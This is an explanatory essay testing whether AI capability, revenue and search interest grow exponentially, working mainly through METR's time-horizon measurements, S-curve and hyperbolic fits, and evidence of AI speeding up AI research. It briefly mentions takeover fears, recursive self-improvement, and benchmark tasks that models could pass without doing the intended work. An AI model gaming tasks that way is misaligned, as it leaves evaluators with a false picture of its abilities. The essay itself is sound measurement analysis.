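# Does AI Growth Follow an Exponential Curve? Testing the Claim on Capability, Revenue and Search Interest

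## What exponential growth means and which series are said to show it

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same proportion in every equal period, so it always takes the same time to double. Many people who build, fund or study artificial intelligence (AI) hold that the ability of AI models grows this way, and that company revenue and public attention grow exponentially as a result. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, said on 13 February 2026 that "there's one fast exponential that's the capability of the model". He was speaking to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who published the conversation as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. By the "end" he meant the arrival of models with the abilities of a country of geniuses, which he thought could be one or two years off. He also described a second exponential that follows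 from the first, the spread of the models through the economy, which he expected to be faster than that of any earlier technology but still to have limits.

Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, had been more guarded a month earlier. She told CNBC that every year people at the company believed the pace could not last, and every year it did. She added that the company could be wrong about the next year, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic President Daniela Amodei says "the exponential continues until it doesn't"*.

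Companies must order data centres a year or two before they can use them, so a lot of money depends on who is right about growth. Dario Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026, after growing roughly tenfold in each of the two previous years. Two more such years would bring it to $1 trillion at the end of 2027, but fivefold annual growth would bring it to only $250 billion. He thought a company that had bought enough computing power for $1 trillion in revenue would go bankrupt even if it made $800 billion. Anthropic therefore buys less computing power than its own growth curve implies. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) sets this beside the 2026 capital spending plans of larger firms: $200 billion at Amazon, up to $185 billion at Alphabet and as much as $135 billion at Meta.

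Policy arguments also rely on the same curves. The best-known chart of AI capability comes from METR, a research non-profit. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write that it helped rally support for a slowdown in AI development from people including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), technology optimists read the chart as a sign that machines will soon do most of what a skilled person can, and some chief executives have changed strategy in case AI replaces whole departments. The article objects that the chart measures neither lost jobs nor the chance of an AI takeover. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, point out that forecasts of this kind already influence what people study and which careers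 they enter.

### Growth rate, doubling time and the log scale

Write y for the quantity and t for time. The growth rate g is the proportional change in y per unit of time:

g = (1/y) × dy/dt

This is also the slope of the natural logarithm of y. Growth is exponential when g has the same value r at all times, and the quantity then follows the formula

y(t) = y₀ × e^(rt)

where y₀ is the starting value. To find the doubling time T, set e^(rT) equal to 2, which gives

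T = ln 2 / r ≈ 0.693 / r

METR's original estimate, from March 2025, was that its capability measure doubled about every seven months. That is a continuous growth rate of 0.693 / 7, or 0.099 per month, which is 1.19 per year. Because growth compounds, the measure multiplies by e^1.19, or about 3.3, over a full year, which is a rise of some 230% rather than 119%. It multiplies by about 11 over two years and by about 1,250 over six. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) contains the same conversion, with growth of over 200% a year and a factor above 1,000 within six years. The paper also describes the systems themselves as more than three times as capable each year, which follows only if capability is proportional to the measure.

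Taking logarithms of the formula for y gives

ln y = ln y₀ + rt

which is the equation of a straight line with slope r. On a log scale, an axis on which equal distances are equal ratios, the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100, and every exponential appears as a straight line whose steepness is its growth rate. This is why advocates of the claim nearly always show a log chart with a line through it.

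METR's evidence for exponential growth is a straight line fitted to the logarithm of each leading model's score against the model's release date. METR reported an R² of 0.98, meaning that the line accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithms. Nguyen and Fithian note in the chart's favour that METR does not use release dates to estimate the scores, so the straight line is an empirical finding, not a product of the method.

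Still, a straight line on a log scale is weaker evidence of exponential growth than it seems. Exponential growth always produces a straight line, but other curves can be nearly straight over a limited stretch, and an R² near 1 is easy to get when a series grows by several powers of ten. An S-curve that has reached a tenth of its ceiling has lost only a tenth of its original slope on a log chart, which few readers would notice among scattered points.

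### Growth rate against level

Plotting a series' growth rate against its level, with time left off the chart, is more informative. An exponential then appears as a flat line at height r, its constant growth rate.

The main rival on the slow side is the S-curve, or logistic curve, which looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling K. Its formula is

y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

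and its growth rate is

g = r(1 − y/K)

Plotted against the level y, the growth rate of a logistic series is a straight line that falls from r when y is tiny to zero when y reaches the ceiling. At the date t₀ the series reaches half its ceiling. This is the inflection point, where absolute growth (the amount added per month or year) is greatest, but the growth rate has already fallen to r/2. A logistic series can therefore add more each year than the year before while its growth rate falls, so someone who watches only the yearly additions will notice the slowdown late.

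On the fast side stands superexponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. The extreme case is the hyperbolic curve

y(t) = C / (t* − t)

where C is a constant and t* is a fixed future date. Here the growth rate is g = y/C, so it rises in proportion to the level. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at t*. No real quantity does that, so a hyperbolic fit must fail at some time before its own end date. People take the shape seriously for AI because AI systems can help with AI research, in which case a higher level of capability could itself raise the growth rate.

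The table gives the growth rate per year for one example of each curve.

| Level y | Exponential (r = 0.5) | Logistic (r = 0.5, K = 100) | Hyperbolic (C = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| 90 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 4.50 |

At level 10, the three series are nearly indistinguishable. The exponential series doubles every 1.4 years indefinitely. The hyperbolic series reaches 20 after one year, 40 after 18 months, and infinity after two years.

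With real data, the growth rate between two observations is ln(y₂/y₁) divided by the time between them, and it is plotted at a level between y₁ and y₂. Amodei told Patel, in round figures, that Anthropic's revenue went from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024, and to $9–10 billion in 2025. The growth rate for 2023 is undefined because revenue started at zero. The rate for 2024 is ln 10, or 2.30 per year, and the rate for 2025 is between 2.20 and 2.30. These two points on the chart are level or very slightly falling, while revenue rose roughly a hundredfold. They are consistent with an exponential, and equally with a logistic curve whose ceiling is far above $10 billion.

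The check is also sensitive to measurement error. If each observation may be off by 10% in either direction, the growth rate may be off by 0.2 per year when computed over one year and by 0.8 per year when computed over three months. The latter error is larger than every growth rate in the exponential column. Longer gaps between observations reduce this error but leave fewer points to plot.

### Fast growth and exponential growth

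In everyday speech "exponential" often just means very fast, but exponential growth can be slow. Savings that earn 2% a year grow exponentially and take 35 years to double. A series that starts at 100 and gains 75 every month rises tenfold in a year, to 1,000, but its growth is linear, and its growth rate falls from 0.56 per month in the first month to 0.08 in the last. Anyone who knew only the first and last values could not distinguish it from an exponential. Calling a series exponential is a claim about the whole path between those values and, when people forecast with it, the path beyond them.

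METR's own measure has grown fast, but not along a single exponential. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, puts its growth after a revision of the estimates at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold a year before 2024. The doubling time fell from roughly 7.6 months to 3.6. The change could be the start of a superexponential curve, a shift from one exponential rate to another, or a temporary burst. The post leans towards a burst and expects a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power.

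No one who claims that revenue is growing exponentially means that it will do so forever. At tenfold a year, $10 billion at the end of 2025 becomes $100 trillion at the end of 2029, which is close to the yearly output of the world economy. Amodei told Patel that the curve cannot go on forever because GDP is only so large, and he guessed that growth would slow somewhat during 2026. The dispute is therefore about whether the growth rate has been constant so far and how much longer it will be.

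### The three kinds of series

Capability scores come from testing models on tasks. METR measures the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% probability. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, has a horizon of about four minutes. METR's chart covers a little over seven years, from models of 2019 to one added in May 2026. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The research group Epoch AI publishes an alternative, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score estimated from results on many benchmarks.

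Hours have a true zero and equal units when they measure time, but they may not measure ability equally well. Nguyen and Fithian find that the jump from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier for AI than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a factor of ten. The ECI has no outside unit to anchor it. On a scale with an arbitrary zero, adding 100 points to every score would lose no information but would change every growth rate computed from the scores. Constant proportional growth is therefore undefined for such an index until someone ties its points to a quantity with a true zero.

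Revenue is the simplest of the series to interpret because dollars have a true zero and equal units, so a doubling means the same thing at any size. The usual figure is run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue, often one month's, scaled up to a full year. For a fast-growing company, it is much higher than revenue over the past twelve months. The history is short. Amodei's series for Anthropic covers three years, and the relevant period for OpenAI begins with the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Revenue measures what customers pay, which depends on price, competition and sales effort as well as on how capable the models are.

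Search interest is Google Trends' index of how often people search for something. It measures a query's share of all searches on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is the query's own peak. Ratios within one query's series are meaningful, so 50 means half the peak share, but the index doesn't count people or searches. The data go back to 2004, though a query such as "ChatGPT" has only about four years of history. Search interest cannot grow exponentially forever, because a query's share cannot exceed 100% of all searches.

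### The main positions

METR describes its own data as exponential because an exponential fits the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve does. The case for faster growth has since strengthened. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in November 2026 METR estimated from internal company data that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Exponential growth has a constant rate, so if the estimate holds, Anthropic's recent progress is either superexponential or has moved to a faster exponential.

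Ge and colleagues argue for the S-curve. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models and found an inflection point of June 2025, which had already passed when they wrote. In their account, one technology levels off while the next is still climbing, so progress appears exponential only as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving.

The remaining position is that the series cannot settle the matter. Ge and colleagues accept that data alone cannot rule out either curve, and present theirs as a plausible alternative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. METR notes that the left side of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, and that small differences in the data there can produce very different estimates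 of the ceiling. It concludes that a logistic curve is a poor fit while no slowdown is visible. A sceptic could conclude from the same sensitivity to small differences that the absence of a visible slowdown is very weak evidence of where the ceiling is.

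## The case that AI capability grows exponentially or faster

The case for exponential growth in AI capability rests mainly on METR's time horizon, because no other series follows so many generations of models in one unit. Ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, last only a few years before the newest models answer nearly all the questions correctly. Researchers then replace them with harder ones whose scores can't be compared with the old scores. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out, this leaves a collection of short curves that do not join up. METR avoided this problem by grading every task by the time a skilled person needs to do it, a unit that does not depend on AI.

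### How METR computes a time horizon

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They needed tasks easy enough for 2019 models and hard enough for 2025 models, so they combined three sets totaling 170 tasks. The easiest set has 66 single-step tasks that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds. HCAST supplied most of the longer tasks, and RE-Bench supplied research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR timed human experts on the tasks and estimated the times it had not measured.

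Each AI model then attempts the same tasks as an agent that can run code, and METR records whether it succeeds. Success becomes rarer as the human time grows. METR summarises the pattern with a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. If p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, the regression is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b ln t

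The constant a sets how well the model does on very short tasks, and b sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. This logistic curve describes one model's success across tasks of different lengths. The S-curve of growth over time has the same formula but is otherwise unrelated.

The time horizon h is the task length at which p is one half. The left side of the equation is then zero, so ln h = a/b, and the regression becomes

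p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

A model with b = 1 and a horizon of four hours would complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

Finally, METR takes the models that led the field at release, plots the logarithm of each one's horizon against its release date, and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks like METR's own that take a person about four hours, such as training an image model that resists inputs designed to fool it. The model may finish such a task in minutes, and the horizon does not mean that it could do any given four hours of someone's job.

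### From seven months to three

METR's March 2025 trend line showed AI models' time horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. The line ran from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs and had a horizon of about an hour. METR kept applying the method to new models through 2025 and found a rate consistent with the earlier trend. This is the best evidence for a plain exponential, because the models released after March 2025 were not used in the original fit.

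In January 2026 METR revised the measure as Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Some of the old tasks had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, or a model could pass them without doing the intended work. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models, since several of the others were no longer available or had been far from the frontier when they came out.

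| Models in the fit | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The top row barely changes, partly because METR had no new estimates for pre-2023 models and reused the old ones. In the other rows, the doubling time shrinks as the starting date moves later, as it would under superexponential growth. METR's original report had already suggested a doubling every three to five months from 2024, but based on only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

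Part of the change, however, comes from the tasks. For models released since 2024, the doubling time is 109 days on the old suite but 89 days on the new one. The new suite lowered the horizon estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones and concedes that the trend is "somewhat sensitive to task composition". The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 also changed, from the 4 hours 50 minutes quoted in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) to a revised 5 hours 20 minutes.

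Plotting growth rate against level shows the same pattern, though less precisely. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 320 minutes in November 2025. The growth rate was about 1.5 per year between GPT-4 and Sonnet, and about 2.2 between Sonnet and Opus. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, and at 170 minutes the later rate would be 1.4, which is no acceleration. The evidence for faster growth therefore depends on the recent models as a group.

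Progress on other measures also sped up in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that growth accelerated by 90% in April 2024 on its capability index, the ECI, and by 40% in October 2024 on METR's time horizon. Both dates are close to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, and to an increase in spending on reinforcement learning. In a later comparison of candidate curves, Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures.

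### Where the task suite ran out

To estimate the horizon, the regression needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. Without enough failures, the data cannot show how long a task must be before the model stops succeeding. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes this problem with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR put its horizon at 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. The 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact, and METR's David Rein warned that the measurement was extremely noisy.

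METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, in March 2026 and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, and METR gives no precise estimates for models above that level.

When a horizon estimate rests on only five tasks, one more success can change it greatly. Under the formula above with b = 1, if the only evidence is a model's record on five tasks of exactly 16 hours, the implied horizon is 10.7 hours if it completes two and 24 hours if it completes three. METR's regression also uses shorter tasks, which steadies the estimate, but those tasks provide little evidence of where a model that passes nearly all of them would begin to fail. The human times for long tasks are also uncertain, because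 METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

The Mythos estimate of at least 16 hours is still modest evidence for the faster of the two growth rates. Opus 4.5 scored 5 hours 20 minutes four months earlier. From that score, a doubling time of 89 days predicts about 14 hours for Mythos, and the older doubling time of 196 days predicts about 8 hours. The uncertainty in Opus 4.5's score, though, is large enough to cover much of the difference.

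### What METR has published since

METR responded with longer tasks and new kinds of measurement. In July 2026 it proposed the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent is usually cheaper below that budget, and the human is usually cheaper above it.

The trial problem was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated from interviews that each further 1% speed-up takes a person about 16 hours and costs roughly $2,500, though it considers the cost figure very uncertain. It then let six AI models start from a record set in March 2026 and spend up to $10,000 a run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 gained about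 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise.

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published an update to the time-horizon work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes tasks far longer than those in the old suite and others that are more open-ended. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. For instance, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

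That split limits which tasks the exponential claim covers. Companies use reinforcement learning to train models on work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, and the time horizon has grown fastest in the years when they have done the most of this training. The new evidence extends the claim to longer tasks of this kind. METR's long series gives no growth rate for work whose quality becomes clear only slowly, such as choosing a research direction.

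### Why growth might be faster than exponential

Advocates of superexponential growth usually argue either that AI speeds up AI research, creating a feedback loop, or that long tasks may need few skills beyond those that shorter tasks need.

The feedback argument depends on AI greatly raising researchers' output, and the evidence for that is mixed. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that this implies that each researcher's total output more than doubled under standard economic assumptions, provided that a line of code is worth as much now as it was then. Others at METR disagree. Even if he is right, doubling each researcher's output would not by itself double the pace at which a company improves its models, because experiments also need computing power, which does not grow when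 people write code faster. The small gains on the NanoGPT speedrun are evidence against a large increase in output, though the AI models that METR tested there are already several generations old.

A person who can do a one-month project can usually do a two-month one, because both call for planning, checking and recovering from mistakes. If models acquire these general skills, their success should fall off more slowly as tasks lengthen, which means a smaller b in METR's formula for the time horizon h, ln h = a/b. The horizon is very sensitive to b. Suppose b is 1 and the horizon is four hours, or 240 minutes. If the model's success on one-minute tasks stays fixed, the horizon rises to almost 16 hours when b falls to 0.8, and to 960 hours, about half a working year, when b falls to 0.5. As b approaches zero, the horizon goes to infinity. A model that did everything at least as reliably as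 experts would have no finite horizon, so a time horizon that tracked progress to that point would have to grow superexponentially before it got there.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a crude test because it estimates how often the company's agents complete its own researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If each group is placed at the middle of its range on a log scale, METR's formula gives a horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, a doubling time of about five months. It also gives b = 1.0 in March and 0.66 in October, a flatter curve, as the argument predicts. But if the October rate on the longer tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, b would have stayed at 1.0 and the curve would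 not have flattened.

These horizons are also far shorter than the 16 hours or more that METR found for Mythos Preview, so the measured horizon depends heavily on which tasks a tester chooses. Nguyen and Fithian found that a tenfold rise is harder to achieve from a longer horizon, which is a reason to doubt that skills carry over so smoothly.

### The hyperbolic fit

Soon after METR measured GPT-5 in 2025, a contributor to an online forum proposed that the horizon was heading for infinity on a fixed date. The proposed curve was

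h(t) = C / (t* − t)^q

where t* is the date at which the curve becomes infinite and q sets how sharply it turns upward. With q = 1 this is the ordinary hyperbolic curve. The idea came from physics, where some quantities diverge in this way near a phase transition. The post's fit with q = 1 had a mean squared error only a third as large as that of the exponential, and put the infinite horizon at 6 November 2025. With q = 2 the date moved to 6 May 2026, and with q = 3 to 15 November 2026. The author considered larger values of q implausible, because they left too long a gap between the first month-long horizon and the infinite one.

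The comparison was flawed because the author fitted the hyperbolic curve to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms, then scored both on the horizons. Fitting to logarithms gives a 10% error on a 1-minute horizon as much weight as a 10% error on a 2-hour horizon, so the exponential was bound to miss the large recent values that dominated the score. When a commenter refitted the exponential to the horizons themselves, its error was 0.107, lower than the 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. The author accepted the correction.

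The original results contained another sign of trouble. The fit kept improving as q rose, up to about 40. The growth rate of this curve is

g = q × (h/C)^(1/q)

so with q = 1 a hundredfold rise in the horizon multiplies the growth rate by 100, but with q = 40 it multiplies it by only 1.12. A hyperbolic curve with a large q is almost an exponential, and the fit was drifting towards one. All three of the dates that the author favoured have also passed. An infinite horizon would mean that models complete at least half of all tasks however long they are, and in October 2026 OpenAI's agents were completing about a third of its research tasks of four to eight hours. The failure of this fit removes one piece of evidence for superexponential growth. It does not touch the shorter doubling times since 2024, which come from METR's own estimates.

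### Anthropic's rate of improvement

In November 2026 METR published two analyses that give more direct evidence of the growth rate, because they use data from inside AI companies. For the 11-week analysis of Anthropic, METR had access to internal benchmark scores, training records, data on computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. From this material, METR judged that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The main published measurement behind that judgment is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

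Because the ECI has no natural zero, "twice as fast" here means twice as many points per year. Adding 100 to every score or multiplying every score by ten would not change the ratio of two slopes, so the comparison does not depend on the index's arbitrary zero or unit. It still assumes that a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down.

The identity of the extra data matters. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 times, and METR's is higher because it includes unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of them by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs ended between July and October 2026. Outsiders who followed only public models would have seen a weaker case. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues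 that with public models alone one could still have explained the data as a single jump when Mythos appeared, and that the internal models rule this out. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems developing their own successors.)

A jump combined with a smaller acceleration remains possible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a one-off gain from Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fits the scores quite well. The jump would raise the level once without changing the later growth rate, while the steeper slope would compound. Neither is enough for a superexponential curve, which would require the slope to keep rising after the break, and a year of scores with one change of slope cannot show that.

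METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, with a best guess of about 80%, according to Infobae. It is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. The causal claim is much less certain than the measurement, since METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Staff who used the strongest internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. METR also says the twofold estimate could be off because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison.

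Readers cannot check the central judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also writes that much of the removed evidence allowed several interpretations. The AECI result is therefore the strongest part of the public case. It makes a constant growth rate at Anthropic unlikely, unless the index gives more points for the same progress at the top of its scale than lower down.

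### OpenAI's pretraining loss

METR's other November analysis concerns pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. The usual score is the log-perplexity, also called the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word or word-piece that came next. A lower loss is better. OpenAI published the loss for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on held-out data from its own code.

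Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit.

The break is surprising because of how loss normally responds to computing power C. The standard relation is

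L = L_min + A × C^(−α)

where L_min is a floor set by the unpredictability of the text and A and α are constants. If computing power grows exponentially, the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks by the same proportion each year. The yearly drops should therefore get smaller, when in fact they became much larger.

Much of the factor of seven, though, reflects how slow the earlier period was. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, a drop of 0.08 in about a year or less. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the reasoning model o3 in April 2025, the loss fell only from about 0.91 to 0.902. The slope of 0.022 averages the early fall and the long plateau, and the pace since February 2026 is at most about twice that of the early fall. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an explanation that requires no feedback from AI. It suggests that OpenAI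 failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research progress in a few large training runs. If so, the steep slope reflects catching up and should flatten once the backlog is gone.

OpenAI gives a similar account. It attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power and less to automation, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi also raises doubts about the measurement, noting that OpenAI changed how it splits text into word-pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, that the figures may not correct for this, and that the amount of held-out text is small.

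A larger problem is that loss and capability have not moved together. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, compared the two in December 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, yet their AECI scores are 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, below both o1 and o3. Reinforcement learning explains the difference, since it improves what a model can do without changing its pretraining loss. The time horizon therefore grew fast in years when loss hardly changed, and a sevenfold change in the slope of loss does not imply a sevenfold change in the growth of capability.

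## The case that AI capability follows an S-curve

Epoch AI attributes the acceleration in AI capability to reasoning models. Ge and colleagues agree that reasoning caused the recent gains but, unlike Epoch, expect them to slow. They argue that new technologies tend to improve very fast at first and then slow down, so a burst from one new technique should fade as it matures.

The three authors, all at the University of Pennsylvania, released their paper in February 2026. Their version for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position*, replaces the question in the title with a statement, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially", and adds a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts. In both versions, they try to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and they offer no rigorous forecast of their own.

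### A single S-curve through METR's data

METR had already fitted a logistic curve in an appendix to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It found an inflection point far in the future and therefore ruled out an early plateau. Ge and colleagues fitted one to newer data, METR's horizons for 15 models that led the field at release, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They chose the curve's ceiling K, initial growth rate r and inflection date t₀ to minimise the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the curve and the measured horizons. The best fit put t₀ at 6 June 2025. On this reading, the gains since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, are the nearly straight middle of an S-curve.

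The paper doesn't give the ceiling K, but a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so K can be estimated from METR's figures around that date. *tdko's Shortform* lists a horizon of 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released on 9 July. A straight line between the two gives 103 minutes on 6 June, the inflection date. The ceiling is therefore about 206 minutes, or just under three and a half hours, so if the curve were right, no model would ever reach a four-hour horizon.

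### Two S-curves multiplied together

A single fitted curve gives no reason for growth to stop. Ge and colleagues therefore built another model in which capability has two parts. Base ability comes from a model's size, its training data and ordinary fine-tuning. Reasoning ability comes from training a model to work through a problem in steps. They multiply the two because reasoning needs a strong base model to work on and makes that base model much more useful:

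h = c × b × (1 + m × s)

Here b is base ability and s is reasoning ability, each rising from 0 to 1 along its own logistic curve. The constant c sets the scale, and m sets how much fully mature reasoning adds. For a model without reasoning, s is zero.

Suppose that both curves have r = 1, that b reaches its midpoint at time 4 and s at time 8, and that c = 1 and m = 55. Capability then develops as follows.

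| Time | Base ability b | Reasoning factor 1 + 55s | Capability h | Growth rate of h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.018 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 1.14 | 0.135 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 7.56 | 6.7 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 28.5 | 28.0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 49.4 | 49.3 | 0.12 |

Until time 4 the growth rate barely changes, and a log chart would show a straight line. By time 6, base ability has nearly stopped growing and adds only 0.12 to the growth rate, while reasoning adds 0.76. Total growth does not clearly slow until around time 8, when reasoning passes its own inflection point, and then it slows quickly. An observer at time 5 would see an almost perfect exponential, although the growth of base ability was already slowing.

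The paper's theorem covers a simpler stack, in which any number k of logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints are multiplied together. Ge and colleagues prove that the product grows exponentially before the first midpoint, continues to grow between the first and the last, and levels off after the last, when at most a fourfold gain remains. They summarise this as exponential progress until the final inflection point, though they note that growth weakens along the way. A curve well before its midpoint adds 1 to the growth rate and a curve well past it adds nothing, so the rate falls from k to zero, losing about 1 at each midpoint. With two curves, the rate is near 2 at the start, about 1 between the midpoints and near 0 at the end. A log chart of such a stack bends downwards throughout, whereas METR's doubling time has become shorter since 2024.

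The "1 +" in the two-part formula avoids this problem. Reasoning adds nothing to the growth rate until m × s is large enough to matter, so a new technology can hold the rate steady, as in the table, or raise it if the new curve is steeper than the old one. The formula can therefore reproduce the acceleration METR reported and still predict a plateau.

Fitted to METR's task results, the model puts the inflection point at 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning, four months after the paper appeared. At the inflection point for reasoning, s is one half, so the model predicts that reasoning can at most double the horizon after that date. Any other gain would have to come from what remains of the base curve.

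However, the data can hardly separate the curve for base ability from the curve for reasoning. The last model without reasoning in the paper's list is Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, a month before the supposed inflection of base ability. After that date, METR's measurements show almost nothing but the product of the two abilities. The same totals could come from base ability that kept growing and reasoning that grew less. The paper's choice between these explanations depends on the curve shape it assumes, which has six adjustable constants for 15 models, compared with two for METR's line. Both curves also depend only on the release date. The formula has no term for computing power, spending or data, so it does not explain what would make either ability level off.

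### What the fit errors show

The single S-curve has a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The paper gives no unit, but it must be minutes squared, because 340 hours squared would mean a typical miss of 18 hours, when the longest horizon in the data was about three hours. The typical miss is therefore about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 minutes for the exponential.

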